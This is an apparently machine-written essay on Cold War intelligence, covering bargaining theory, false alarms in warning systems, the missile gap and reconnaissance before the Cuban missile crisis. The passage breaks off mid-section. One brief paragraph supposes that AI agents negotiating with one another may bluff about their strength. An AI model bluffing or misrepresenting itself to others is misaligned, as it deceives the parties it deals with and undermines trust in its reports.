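# How intelligence about adversaries averted or provoked conflict in the Cold War, and what it suggests about AI agents that model each other

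## Why knowing an adversary can prevent a war or start one

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union spent heavily on finding out what the other could do and what it was planning. Analysts used material from spies, radio intercepts, high-flying aircraft and eventually satellites to write estimates for political leaders. Some estimates eased tensions. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had shown the US government that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans feared. Other estimates raised tensions or failed to warn of an attack. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973 even though Israel had excellent sources. In the early 1980s, Soviet officers searched the West for signs of a nuclear attack that no Western government was preparing.

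A government can evidently misjudge a rival whether it has a lot of information or only a little. Bargaining theory, which concerns when two parties with opposed interests will settle, and the study of surprise attacks both help explain why.

### Capability, intention and the second-order model

An adversary's capability is what it can do, and its intention is what it plans to do. For a pedestrian at the kerb, whether an approaching lorry has room to stop is a question of capability, and whether the driver means to stop is a question of intention. She may also wonder whether the driver has seen her and expects her to wait. Her answer is a second-order model, which is a picture of what the other party believes about you. She can be right that the lorry has room to stop and that the driver means well, and still be hit because he assumed she would stay put. Two or more parties engage in mutual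 modelling when each forms and uses predictions of the others' beliefs, aims and actions.

Governments usually find a rival's capability easier to judge than its intentions, because tanks and missiles leave hard evidence that cameras can often record. In *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, the political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi (1995) accepts this only in part, because capability also includes morale, doctrine, the quality of an army's communications and its skill with new weapons, which photographs can't show. He also separates a rival's basic intentions, which are what it would like to bring about, from its immediate ones, which are what it is about to do. A government can correctly judge that its neighbour wants a war some day and still misjudge whether it will attack this week.

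An adversary's intentions are also hard to discover because they may not be settled. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) takes intentions to be the ways a state feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies, and these usually fall well short of a worked-out plan. Leaders may not know what they would do in a crisis that has not happened yet, and spies cannot discover a decision that leaders have not made.

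### A bargain with a hidden fact

Information about a rival can affect the chance of war by changing what each side expects to gain from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) notes that wars are costly, so two sides who know this should prefer some settlement to a fight. In his illustration, two players can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 for an even chance at the whole sum. The fight is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that leaves each more than $30. Such splits exist because fighting would destroy $40 between them. But if each player feels certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both.

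Fearon asks what keeps rational leaders from finding the deal. His first answer is that one side has private information about its own strength or resolve, and has reason to hide or misstate it.

In a simple example, a challenger demands a share of a prize worth 100 from the defender who holds it, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10. A strong challenger wins a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.4, but only the challenger knows its type. War is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to the strong type and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to the weak type, so the strong type accepts an offer of at least 60 and the weak type an offer of at least 30. The defender thinks the two types are equally likely and makes a single offer.

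| Defender's offer | If the challenger is strong | If the challenger is weak | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Accepts; defender keeps 40 | Accepts; defender keeps 40 | 40 |
| 30 | Fights; defender nets 20 | Accepts; defender keeps 70 | 45 |

The defender's best offer is 30, which leads to war half the time even though neither side is foolish or likes fighting. If the defender knows which challenger it faces, it offers 60 to the strong one and 30 to the weak one, keeps 55 on average, and never fights. The extra 10 equals the average loss from war, since a war wastes 20 and happened half the time. Fearon's own model reverses the roles, so that one state decides how much territory to take from another without knowing how willing the other is to fight. The trade-off is the same, because taking more territory brings a larger gain if it works but a higher risk of war.

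Once the defender puts the chance of a strong challenger above 60%, its better choice is to offer 60, which avoids war. So a defender that overestimates its rival's strength concedes more than it needs to but keeps the peace, while one that underestimates it may end up at war. A single bargain leaves out a lot, though. Over several years, a frightened defender can also build weapons, and its rival will notice them.

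The strong challenger can't prove its strength by announcing it, because a weak challenger would announce the same thing and would gain 30 if the defender believed it. In July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Fearon recounts that German leaders gave the warning little weight because they knew Russia had reason to give it whether or not it meant to fight. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

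A signal convinces only if a bluffer would be unwilling to send it. Building weapons, signing an alliance and mobilising troops can all convince a defender, but mobilisation does so largely because it makes war more likely. A satellite photograph does not depend on the rival's word, so intelligence of this kind can show the defender what kind of rival it faces without either side mobilising. In theory, this is the best argument that espionage can keep the peace, but it holds only to the extent that the rival cannot fake the evidence.

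Scholars dispute how much of real war the theory explains. Fearon deliberately sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer the harm. Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is much like explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. The example above partly supports him, because the ignorant defender always offers 30 and whether war follows depends on which challenger it faces.

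### What better information cannot cure, and what it can worsen

Some wars would happen even if both sides had perfect information. In a commitment problem, both sides know the facts but neither can trust the other to keep a bargain later. With the same prize of 100 and costs of 10 for each side, suppose everybody knows that the challenger wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.4 if the defender does. Striking first is then worth 60 to the challenger and 50 to the defender. These add up to 110, so no division of the prize gives both of them enough to hold back. Fearon shows that this happens whenever the advantage of striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. He doubts that leaders often face a situation this stark, even in 1914, and gives more weight to preventive war, in which a declining state attacks because a rising one cannot commit to staying moderate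 once it is strong. Powell (2006) argues that commitment problems may help explain wars that explanations based on information cannot fully account for.

Better information can also feed the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive steps look to the other like preparations for attack. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but such a fleet could also raid a rival's coast or cut off its colonies. When Germany began building a powerful navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany did intend to use its navy against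 Britain, but the British often overlooked that the Royal Navy already threatened German trade and colonies.

In that case, the British understood Germany fairly well but had a poor sense of how they themselves looked to Germany. A more accurate count of German ships would not have corrected this. It might have made the error worse, because each new ship is real evidence of capability, which a worried observer easily mistakes for evidence of intention.

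A rival can also lose bargaining power when its weakness is exposed. Suppose the defender in the example feared that the challenger was strong and was ready to concede 60. If the challenger is actually weak, it can expect only 30 once the defender learns the truth. It therefore has a strong reason to resist inspection, and it may see the defender's attempts to learn about it as a threat in themselves.

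Knowing an adversary can also make a state bolder. According to Fearon, before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, a far superior intelligence service gave the Japanese military a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in Northeast Asia, which it used to build an effective offensive plan. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty if the attack began immediately. Russian leaders thought their own victory almost certain and refused any real compromise over Korea or Manchuria. Japan could not correct them, because the Russians had no reason to believe bare claims about the quality of Japanese forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Most historians who have studied the case closely think the Japanese would have settled if the Russians had been willing to. Russian ignorance probably did at least as much harm as Japanese intelligence,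 but the intelligence made an attack look feasible.

How dangerous this is depends on how vulnerable a state feels. Jervis points out that states that could survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other side does, rather than act at the first ambiguous sign of a threat. A government that thinks it could lose everything in the first hour does not have time to wait, so it will rely heavily on its warning system.

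### False alarms and missed warnings

A warning system can err by reporting an attack that is not coming (a false alarm) or by failing to report one that is (a missed warning). It relies on indicators, which are observable events, such as a call-up of reservists, that analysts treat as evidence of a coming attack.

Suppose an adversary prepares an attack in 1 week out of 1,000, and a certain indicator fires in 90% of those weeks and in 5% of quiet ones. That sounds like a useful indicator. But take 100,000 weeks. In 100 of them the adversary is preparing an attack, and the indicator fires in 90. The other 99,900 are quiet, and it fires in 4,995 of those. Out of 5,085 alarms, then, 90 are real:

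0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.018

About 1.8% of alarms correspond to a real attack, so there are roughly 55 false alarms for every true one. The indicator also misses one attack in ten. If it caught every attack, the share of true alarms would rise only to about 2%. Cutting false alarms from 5% of quiet weeks to 0.5% would raise that share to about 15%, though stricter criteria of that kind usually miss more real attacks.

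Several independent indicators predict an attack much better than one does. If two of this quality fire together, the chance of an attack is about 24%, and if three do, it is about 85%. But a second report that repeats the first adds no evidence, so an analyst who counts one rumour as three reports will put the chance of an attack at about 85% when the evidence supports only 1.8%.

The timing of a warning also matters. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision analysis that revisits Pearl Harbor, describes an analyst who updates the probabilities as signals arrive and must choose between alerting the decision maker now and waiting to learn more. Waiting reduces false alarms but leaves less time to act on a warning.

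Because attacks are rare, a forecaster who always predicts peace can have an excellent record and still be useless. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) repeats the story of a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worriers came to him with predictions of war. "I denied it each time," he said. "I was only wrong twice." Conversely, if analysts rightly predict an attack and the attacker calls it off because surprise is gone, the prediction turns out false and the analysts lose credibility. Warning systems are therefore hard to improve by experience, since nobody can be sure which past alarms were false.

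### Signal, noise and expectation

Much of the vocabulary for this comes from Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, the American research organisation. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) studied how Japan's attack on the American fleet in December 1941 came as a surprise. She distinguished signals, the evidence that points to what an adversary is about to do, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading material around it. She found that the United States had not lacked signals. "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy," she wrote, in a passage quoted in The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*. But the signals were scattered among several agencies, and no one at the centre had put them together. Secrecy rules restricted access to some, while others competed with evidence that Japan would move south or into Siberia.

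Sorting signal from noise takes some prior idea of what to look for, and that idea can lead to misperception. Jervis argues that decision makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident. He draws on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed subjects some playing cards with the suits and colours reversed. The subjects took longer to recognise these than ordinary cards, and at first sometimes mistook them for ordinary ones. Jervis adds that contradictory news is especially easy to explain away when it arrives bit by bit, because each piece is small.

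Jervis does not think this is necessarily irrational, and the arithmetic of the indicator supports him. A government that believes its rival prepares an attack in one week out of ten, rather than one in a thousand, should read the same alarm as a 67% chance of war. Two competent staffs can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same call-up of reserves because they held different beliefs the week before. Being right also does not prove that someone had an open mind. On Jervis's account, Churchill and Chamberlain both fitted each of Hitler's moves into their existing views, and Churchill's happened to be correct.

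A common source of wrong expectations is mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary sees the situation and reasons about it as you do. Jervis quotes the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper on the British prime minister: "If Chamberlain wanted peace, so must Hitler." Trevor-Roper attributed this assumption to Chamberlain's narrow background in business and city politics. Jervis is wary of that explanation because the views of many other prominent Britons of the 1930s do not fit the pattern.

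Jervis recommends that decision makers state in advance what evidence would count against their view, and that they keep devil's advocates, preferably people who really believe the unpopular case. Betts, writing ten years later, is much gloomier. He counts devil's advocacy among the standard remedies, along with worst-case analysis and reorganisation, and judges that they are either impractical, given how little time leaders have, or solve old problems but create new ones. For instance, a staff that always assumes the worst will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. He concludes that no reorganisation can eliminate warning failures, because evidence stays ambiguous, reforms decay, and leaders often dismiss correct estimates.

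This is persuasive as far as it goes, though it may still be possible to reduce the failure rate without eliminating failures. Ben-Zvi criticizes some of the writing on misperception for underrating people's ability to overcome their preconceptions and for neglecting what happens after they do. Leaders may perceive a threat correctly, believe that they can and should respond, and still be unprepared when the attack comes.

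The bargaining example and the arithmetic of alarms can also apply to AI agents. Agents that negotiate or compete with one another have to estimate what the other can do, what its goals are and what it predicts they will do, and they too may have reason to bluff. As with governments, better predictions might lead them to settle more often or to strike sooner.

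## The missile gap and the satellites that ended it, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead from Soviet territory to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Over the next three years, many Americans came to believe mistakenly in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in ICBMs. The former intelligence official Greg Thielmann notes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during those years.

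The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. He bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and when his son asked why, he explained that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. In terms of the bargaining example, he was a weak challenger claiming to be a strong one. But he could point to a real missile test and a real satellite, and Washington had few ways of checking the rest. In February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs was under way. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's collection of CIA histories and documents, shows that in June a CIA paper accepted this as fact.

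### Counting missiles nobody had seen

An earlier mistake about bombers strongly influenced the early missile figures in the National Intelligence Estimates, which set out the American agencies' joint judgements. In July 1955, American attachés watching an air display in Moscow counted 28 Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed, used the factory's floor space to estimate how many more it could build, and projected roughly 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. This was also about the number the Soviet Union would need for an attack on the United States, according to American targeting studies.

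A group of CIA economists doubted the official estimate of Soviet Bison bombers because of the numbers painted on the aircraft's tails. These ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so output was about half the official figure. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, argues that Sputnik ended the dispute without correcting the assumption behind it. The agencies dropped their projection of 500 bombers and, in November 1957, projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

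If Kaplan is right, the analysts were confident that the Soviet Union intended to be able to destroy American forces, and they deduced its capability from that intention, which is the reverse of the usual order.

The estimates also described what the Soviet Union could build, which the public then compared with what the United States planned to build. The Defense Department did not start giving Congress a forecast of the probable Soviet force until January 1960. The change was based partly on a count of Soviet missile tests. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace. This led to lower projections, but they were still far too high.

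The table shows how many ICBM launchers successive estimates projected for mid-1961 and mid-1963. The figures come from Bird and Bird, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the September 1961 estimate as printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Army and Navy | Air Force |
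|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, for mid-1961 | 140–200 | Low end of majority range | 185 |
| August 1960, for mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961, for mid-1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961, for that date | 10–25 | Agreed with majority | About 50 (mid-1961) |
| **Actual, mid-1961** | **4** | | |
| February 1960, for mid-1963 | 350–450 | Low end of majority range | 640 |
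| August 1960, for mid-1963 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961, for mid-1963 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 |
| September 1961, for mid-1963 | 75–125 | Agreed with majority | About 250 |
| **Actual, mid-1963** | **91** | | |

The Air Force thought that Moscow wanted decisive superiority, while most of the other agencies expected it to settle for less because superiority would cost too much. Each service also had money at stake. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would run and which would draw money away from the Army and Navy. The CIA's historians say the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them, but Thielmann finds it hard to reach firm conclusions about the Air Force's motives.

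Budgets can't fully explain the overestimates, because the CIA's figure of 150 was also far too high, and the CIA had no bomber wings to gain from it. Soviet engineers kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, which gave CIA analysts reasonable grounds to expect the military to deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was enormous, needed elaborate support facilities, and used a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The Soviet leadership had decided to field very few and wait for a smaller successor. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the United States also underestimated Soviet deployments, and did so for much longer than the roughly three years in which it expected a missile gap.

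Some CIA officers were puzzled that they could find so little evidence of Soviet missiles. Roland Inlow, who ran the agency's missile branch, used the experience of American contractors to calculate that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers. An effort of that size should have left traces everywhere. Finding so few was strong evidence against such a force if Soviet methods resembled American ones, but an annex to the June 1961 estimate (CIA, 1961) warned that the two countries might not operate missiles in the same way, which limited such analogies.

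### What the aircraft missed and the satellites found

Until 1960, the best pictures came from the U-2, an American spy plane that flew very high over Soviet territory. One found the main ICBM test site, at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, in August 1957. But the 24 flights photographed only part of the country. The Soviet government, which had rejected Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial inspection, complained bitterly about them, and Eisenhower suspended them for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. The flights over the Soviet Union ended after 1 May 1960, when Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected missile sites.

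Day recounts in *Of myths and missiles* that while large areas of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed, Air Force analysts could reply to skeptics that the missiles were in those areas. To disprove this, the skeptics needed wide coverage more than detailed photographs.

In August 1960, the first successful camera mission of Corona, a secret American satellite programme, brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. The images were much less sharp than the U-2's, and this first batch gave no direct evidence about deployed ICBMs. The December mission was the first to photograph an ICBM site. By the following summer, many suspected sites had turned out to be something else or still under construction.

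A rough calculation shows why photographic coverage mattered. The analysts came to believe that a typical missile complex had eight launchers, so a force of 200 would need 25 complexes. If these were scattered at random across suitable areas, photographs covering a tenth of those areas would have a 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, chance of missing every complex. With half the areas covered, the chance would be 0.5²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million. Real complexes needed railways and so were not scattered at random, which made the true odds less extreme. Still, photographing half the areas would be nearly enough to rule out a large hidden force, though it would miss a force of only two complexes about a quarter of the time.

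Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, also reported in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and that the Soviet ICBM force barely existed. The CIA did not consider his word alone enough, but it mattered more once the photographs supported it, because the two sources were independent.

On 21 September 1961, the agencies issued the estimate NIE 11-8/1-61. According to the text the State Department printed, they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They put the current Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers that could hit the United States, with the upper figure allowing for some they had not detected. They expected little growth until the smaller missile was ready, probably in the second half of 1962. Even the low figure was more than twice the real number, but the forecast for mid-1963 was right.

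The same estimate was less reassuring for Western Europe. It put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of NATO countries. This was about the same number as before, and the new evidence made analysts more confident of it. Khrushchev had been bluffing about intercontinental missiles, but he did have many medium-range ones, and this difference became important in Cuba.

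The Air Force still dissented. Its intelligence chief believed that about 50 Soviet ICBM launchers had been operational in mid-1961. One of his reasons, printed in the State Department's fuller version of the estimate, was that the USSR's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability." Khrushchev wanted Americans to draw this inference, and a rival's boldness is very poor evidence of strength when the rival is acting boldly in order to look strong.

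### Telling Moscow

President Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, so the White House was embarrassed when his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters early in 1961 that he had found no such gap. By autumn the White House wanted people to know there was no gap, because Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers over their access to West Berlin and a reputation for weakness would make it harder to resist him.

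On 21 October 1961, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, addressed business leaders in Hot Springs, Virginia. According to a press report reposted in Realtime 1960s' *Kennedy Spokesman Anyone Who Attacks U.S. Will Be Destroyed*, he said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take Soviet boasts at face value. The long excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength* list American forces, including 600 heavy bombers, but give no figure for Soviet missiles. Gilpatric's central claim was that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first.

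Gilpatric spoke for the whole administration. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), he recalled that the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, prepared parts of the speech, the secretary of state made changes, and Kennedy read it beforehand. The speech was meant to convince Moscow that Washington would meet any threat over Berlin, and to persuade the NATO allies to accept a strategy that relied more on conventional forces. He told another interviewer, for the Boston broadcaster WGBH, that after the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in April 1961, the administration particularly wanted Khrushchev to see that it did not feel weak.

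American officials also briefed the NATO governments in detail, knowing that Soviet agents had penetrated some of them. A letter from Columbia University's School of International Affairs, held by the National Library of Medicine, summarizes the message to Moscow as "we know what you have" and says the speech would have infuriated a Soviet intelligence officer.

This changed Khrushchev's second-order model, his picture of what the Americans believed, though it taught him nothing about his own missiles. He had hoped that the Americans would make concessions out of fear, and now he knew that they were not afraid, or at least had much less reason to be. His bluff had helped to produce the fear behind the American build-up, but exposing the bluff did not stop the build-up. Gilpatric announced faster deliveries of Polaris submarines and more production capacity for Minuteman, a new ICBM. The administration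 eventually settled on 1,000 Minutemen, after the Air Force had asked for at least 2,000.

### Why Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba

In spring 1962, Khrushchev decided to secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States discovered them that October. Several scholars link the decision to the exposure of his bluff about Soviet missile strength. Roger Hilsman, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau in 1961, argued in *To Move a Nation* (1967) that the missiles were a quick and cheap remedy for Soviet strategic weakness. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush made a related argument in *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1966).

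The missile numbers fit this explanation well. Khrushchev was short of missiles that could reach America from Soviet territory but had plenty of shorter-range ones, which could reach American cities from Cuba. He planned to send about 40 launchers there, when the Soviet Union had only 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962. Moscow had also noticed the speech, since the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, answered it at a Communist Party congress two days later.

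Khrushchev knew he was behind before Gilpatric's speech, and he might have wanted missiles in Cuba even if the United States had not exposed Soviet weakness. The speech plausibly made them more urgent, because he could no longer pretend to be ahead. He decided to send them about seven months after the speech, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

In his memoirs, *Khrushchev Remembers* (1970), Khrushchev says that he put missiles in Cuba to deter another American invasion, though he admits that they would also have evened out the balance of power. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali's *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), which draws on Soviet archives, gives considerable weight to his fears for Cuba. He had good grounds for them, since Washington followed the Bay of Pigs with a covert campaign against Fidel Castro's government. But Soviet troops with short-range weapons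 might have deterred an invasion without threatening distant American cities. The explanation also suited him afterwards, because it let him present the withdrawal of the missiles as a success once Kennedy had promised not to invade.

Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow, in the second edition of *Essence of Decision* (1999), put more emphasis on Berlin. Khrushchev had told Americans that he would return to the Berlin question after their elections in November 1962, by which time he expected the missiles to be ready. Gilpatric's view was similar. He said in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he had regarded the missiles as an important tactical step that would complicate American dealings with NATO and over Berlin, rather than as a major strategic move.

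Philip Nash argues in *The Other Missiles of October* (1997) that the Jupiters, American medium-range missiles that became operational in Turkey in 1962, also helped provoke the Soviet deployment in Cuba. Khrushchev resented them and wrote that Americans would now learn how it felt to have enemy missiles pointing at them. The Jupiters may have given him the idea and a justification, but the 15 missiles were vulnerable and added little to an American arsenal that already outmatched his.

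Khrushchev probably had all of these motives. Soviet weakness makes the others easier to understand, since with a large ICBM force at home he would have needed Cuba less to put pressure on Berlin or to answer the Jupiters. The case that Gilpatric's speech was decisive is much weaker.

### Learning a weakness and announcing it

Even if Washington had kept the September estimate secret, Kennedy would have known that he did not need to concede anything over Berlin out of fear of Soviet ICBMs, which is the benefit of information in the bargaining example. Gilpatric found that announcing the Soviet weakness also made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier, but the announcement took away the reputation for missile strength that Khrushchev had spent four years building.

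Saying nothing was also dangerous, because a leader who thinks his bluff is still working may push too far and be surprised when the other side refuses to give way. Telling Khrushchev privately would have humiliated him less, but it would not have reassured the allies, and he might have dismissed the message as an American bluff.

American analysts did not foresee how Khrushchev would respond. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reproduces an estimate, written after the September revision, in which analysts saw no sign that Soviet leaders thought they could make local moves that carried a serious risk of general war. This was a sensible reading of a country with so few ICBMs, but within a year Khrushchev had made such a move, quite possibly because he had so few.

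## Cuba, 1962: what reconnaissance found and what it missed

Soviet ships carrying the first men and equipment for Khrushchev's deployment reached Cuba in the last days of July 1962. American analysts soon noticed the ships because they behaved like earlier ones that had taken Soviet arms abroad and were coming in unprecedented numbers. On 9 August the CIA told President Kennedy that at least half of some 32 vessels were probably carrying arms, though it did not believe any combat troops were on board. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), a review written for the agency's director that November, quotes many of these daily reports.

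The director, John McCone, expected worse, and from 10 August he told colleagues, and then Kennedy, that Khrushchev might put medium-range ballistic missiles (MRBMs) in Cuba because he knew the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear missiles. On 29 August a U-2 photographed sites for the SA-2, the anti-aircraft missile that had brought down an American U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960. McCone left for his honeymoon on the French Riviera the next day. He cabled from there that such costly defences were hard to explain unless they were meant to hide something like MRBMs.

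Hardly anyone in Washington agreed. The Soviet Union had supplied SA-2s to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, and no ballistic missiles had followed, so the sites in Cuba were weak evidence that ballistic missiles were coming. McCone's reasoning also seems to have been partly wrong. *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) cites Anatoli Gribkov, a Soviet general who helped plan the operation. He said the SA-2s were there to defend the ballistic missiles against air attack, and that Khrushchev trusted camouflage to hide the missiles from cameras.

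### The estimate of 19 September

On 19 September the American agencies issued Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). It judged that Moscow's main aim was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. It recognised that medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage. But it argued that deploying them would break with Soviet practice and carry far greater risks than Soviet leaders had so far accepted, and that it might provoke the intervention Moscow wanted to deter. It considered even a submarine base more likely.

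Nobody doubted that the Soviet Union had such missiles, so the question was whether it intended to put them in Cuba. The answer depended on a second-order model, meaning the analysts' view of what Khrushchev believed about the United States. They correctly believed that the United States would not tolerate the missiles, but wrongly assumed that Khrushchev believed this too.

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), stressing how little evidence his staff had. In the six months before 14 October, human observers in Cuba supplied more than a thousand pieces of information. An internal inquiry later found eight that could relate to offensive missiles. Kent thought that two or three of those should have made the analysts stop and reconsider, but none had arrived by 19 September. He speculates that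 Khrushchev saw American acceptance of setbacks at the Bay of Pigs, in Berlin and in Laos as a sign of weakening resolve. The analysts missed Khrushchev's decision to send the missiles, Kent writes, because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." He claims some vindication, since Washington reacted as the analysts had predicted and Khrushchev had to retreat.

Kent is right that there was little direct evidence, but the indirect evidence supported his conclusion less well than he allows. The estimate relied heavily on Soviet precedent, and Lehman points out that Moscow had departed from precedent only a month earlier. During Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea, it had sped up arms deliveries and let Soviet crews take six submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. The Soviet Union had also briefly put medium-range missiles in East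 Germany in 1959, as Matthias Uhl and Vladimir Ivkin showed in *Operation Atom* (2001), but the analysts believed it had never stationed such missiles outside its own territory.

Kent also resents being told by critics to see the world through Soviet eyes, since his Soviet experts already tried to do that. But they seem to have assumed that Khrushchev understood American politics as accurately as they did, which is a subtle form of mirror-imaging. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) concludes that being aware of mental traps is not enough to avoid them.

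In the text of the estimate, the analysts did warn that Soviet planners had almost certainly considered putting nuclear weapons in Cuba, so the possibility needed careful examination even though it ran counter to Soviet policy. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders that reviewed the episode in February 1963, complained that the analysts had left this warning out of their conclusions. The National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, has published the board's review.

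### Five weeks of restricted flights

A mistaken estimate would have mattered less if the United States had kept photographing the whole island. U-2s usually flew the length of Cuba twice a month, but after the flight of 5 September, none photographed the west of the island until 14 October.

Two U-2 incidents elsewhere had made officials nervous. On 30 August, a U-2 collecting air samples strayed over the Soviet island of Sakhalin for nine minutes, and about nine days later China shot down a U-2 with a Taiwan-based pilot. Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared that losing another over Cuba would bring condemnation abroad and demands at home for an invasion, while he was trying to negotiate over Berlin. Congressional elections were also approaching, and Cuba was the issue most likely to hurt the administration.

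The White House also distrusted its own intelligence officers. Before a meeting on 10 September, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked the committee that planned reconnaissance whether anyone involved in the missions might want to provoke an incident. The committee members were offended, but Bundy had some reason to ask. Holland reports that McCone had suggested in August that the United States fake a provocation at Guantánamo, its naval base in Cuba, as a pretext for overthrowing Castro. McCone understood Khrushchev's plans better than his colleagues did, but his eagerness to act made them less willing to listen to him.

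At the meeting, Rusk persuaded the others to replace long flights across the island with four short ones, two over international waters and two that would briefly cross small areas well away from the known SA-2 sites. The CIA launched a U-2 only when forecasters expected less than 25% cloud, and the weather over the remaining targets was too bad on 20 of the next 26 days, so the four flights took until 7 October to complete. They found no ballistic missiles.

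Lehman's reconstruction shows that the flight restrictions and the weather together delayed discovery by up to four weeks. The first large missile equipment probably reached Cuba on the ship *Omsk* on 7 or 8 September, and the *Poltava* brought more on 15 September. Trucks moved the equipment by night to San Cristóbal, in the west, where the earliest a flight could have photographed it was about 17 September. More flights before then would probably have found nothing.

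Officials later disagreed about who had caused the delay. Kennedy formally approved every flight his advisers requested, but Holland shows that the CIA had stopped requesting flights over the SA-2 sites because senior officials had made clear they would refuse them. The advisory board also found that nobody had told the committee approving the flights how badly the weather was delaying them, so the committee had no chance to reconsider.

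### Ground reports from San Cristóbal

While U-2s avoided western Cuba, Cubans on the ground were watching convoys. But Cubans had been reporting missiles for years, and all 211 reports of missile activity in the CIA's files from before January 1962 were false or the result of a misunderstanding. If analysts had known nothing else, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate such probabilities, would have given the next report a 1 in 213 chance of being true, or about 0.5%. That estimate assumes conditions had stayed the same, but about 85 Soviet ships had probably carried military equipment to Cuba between mid-July and late September.

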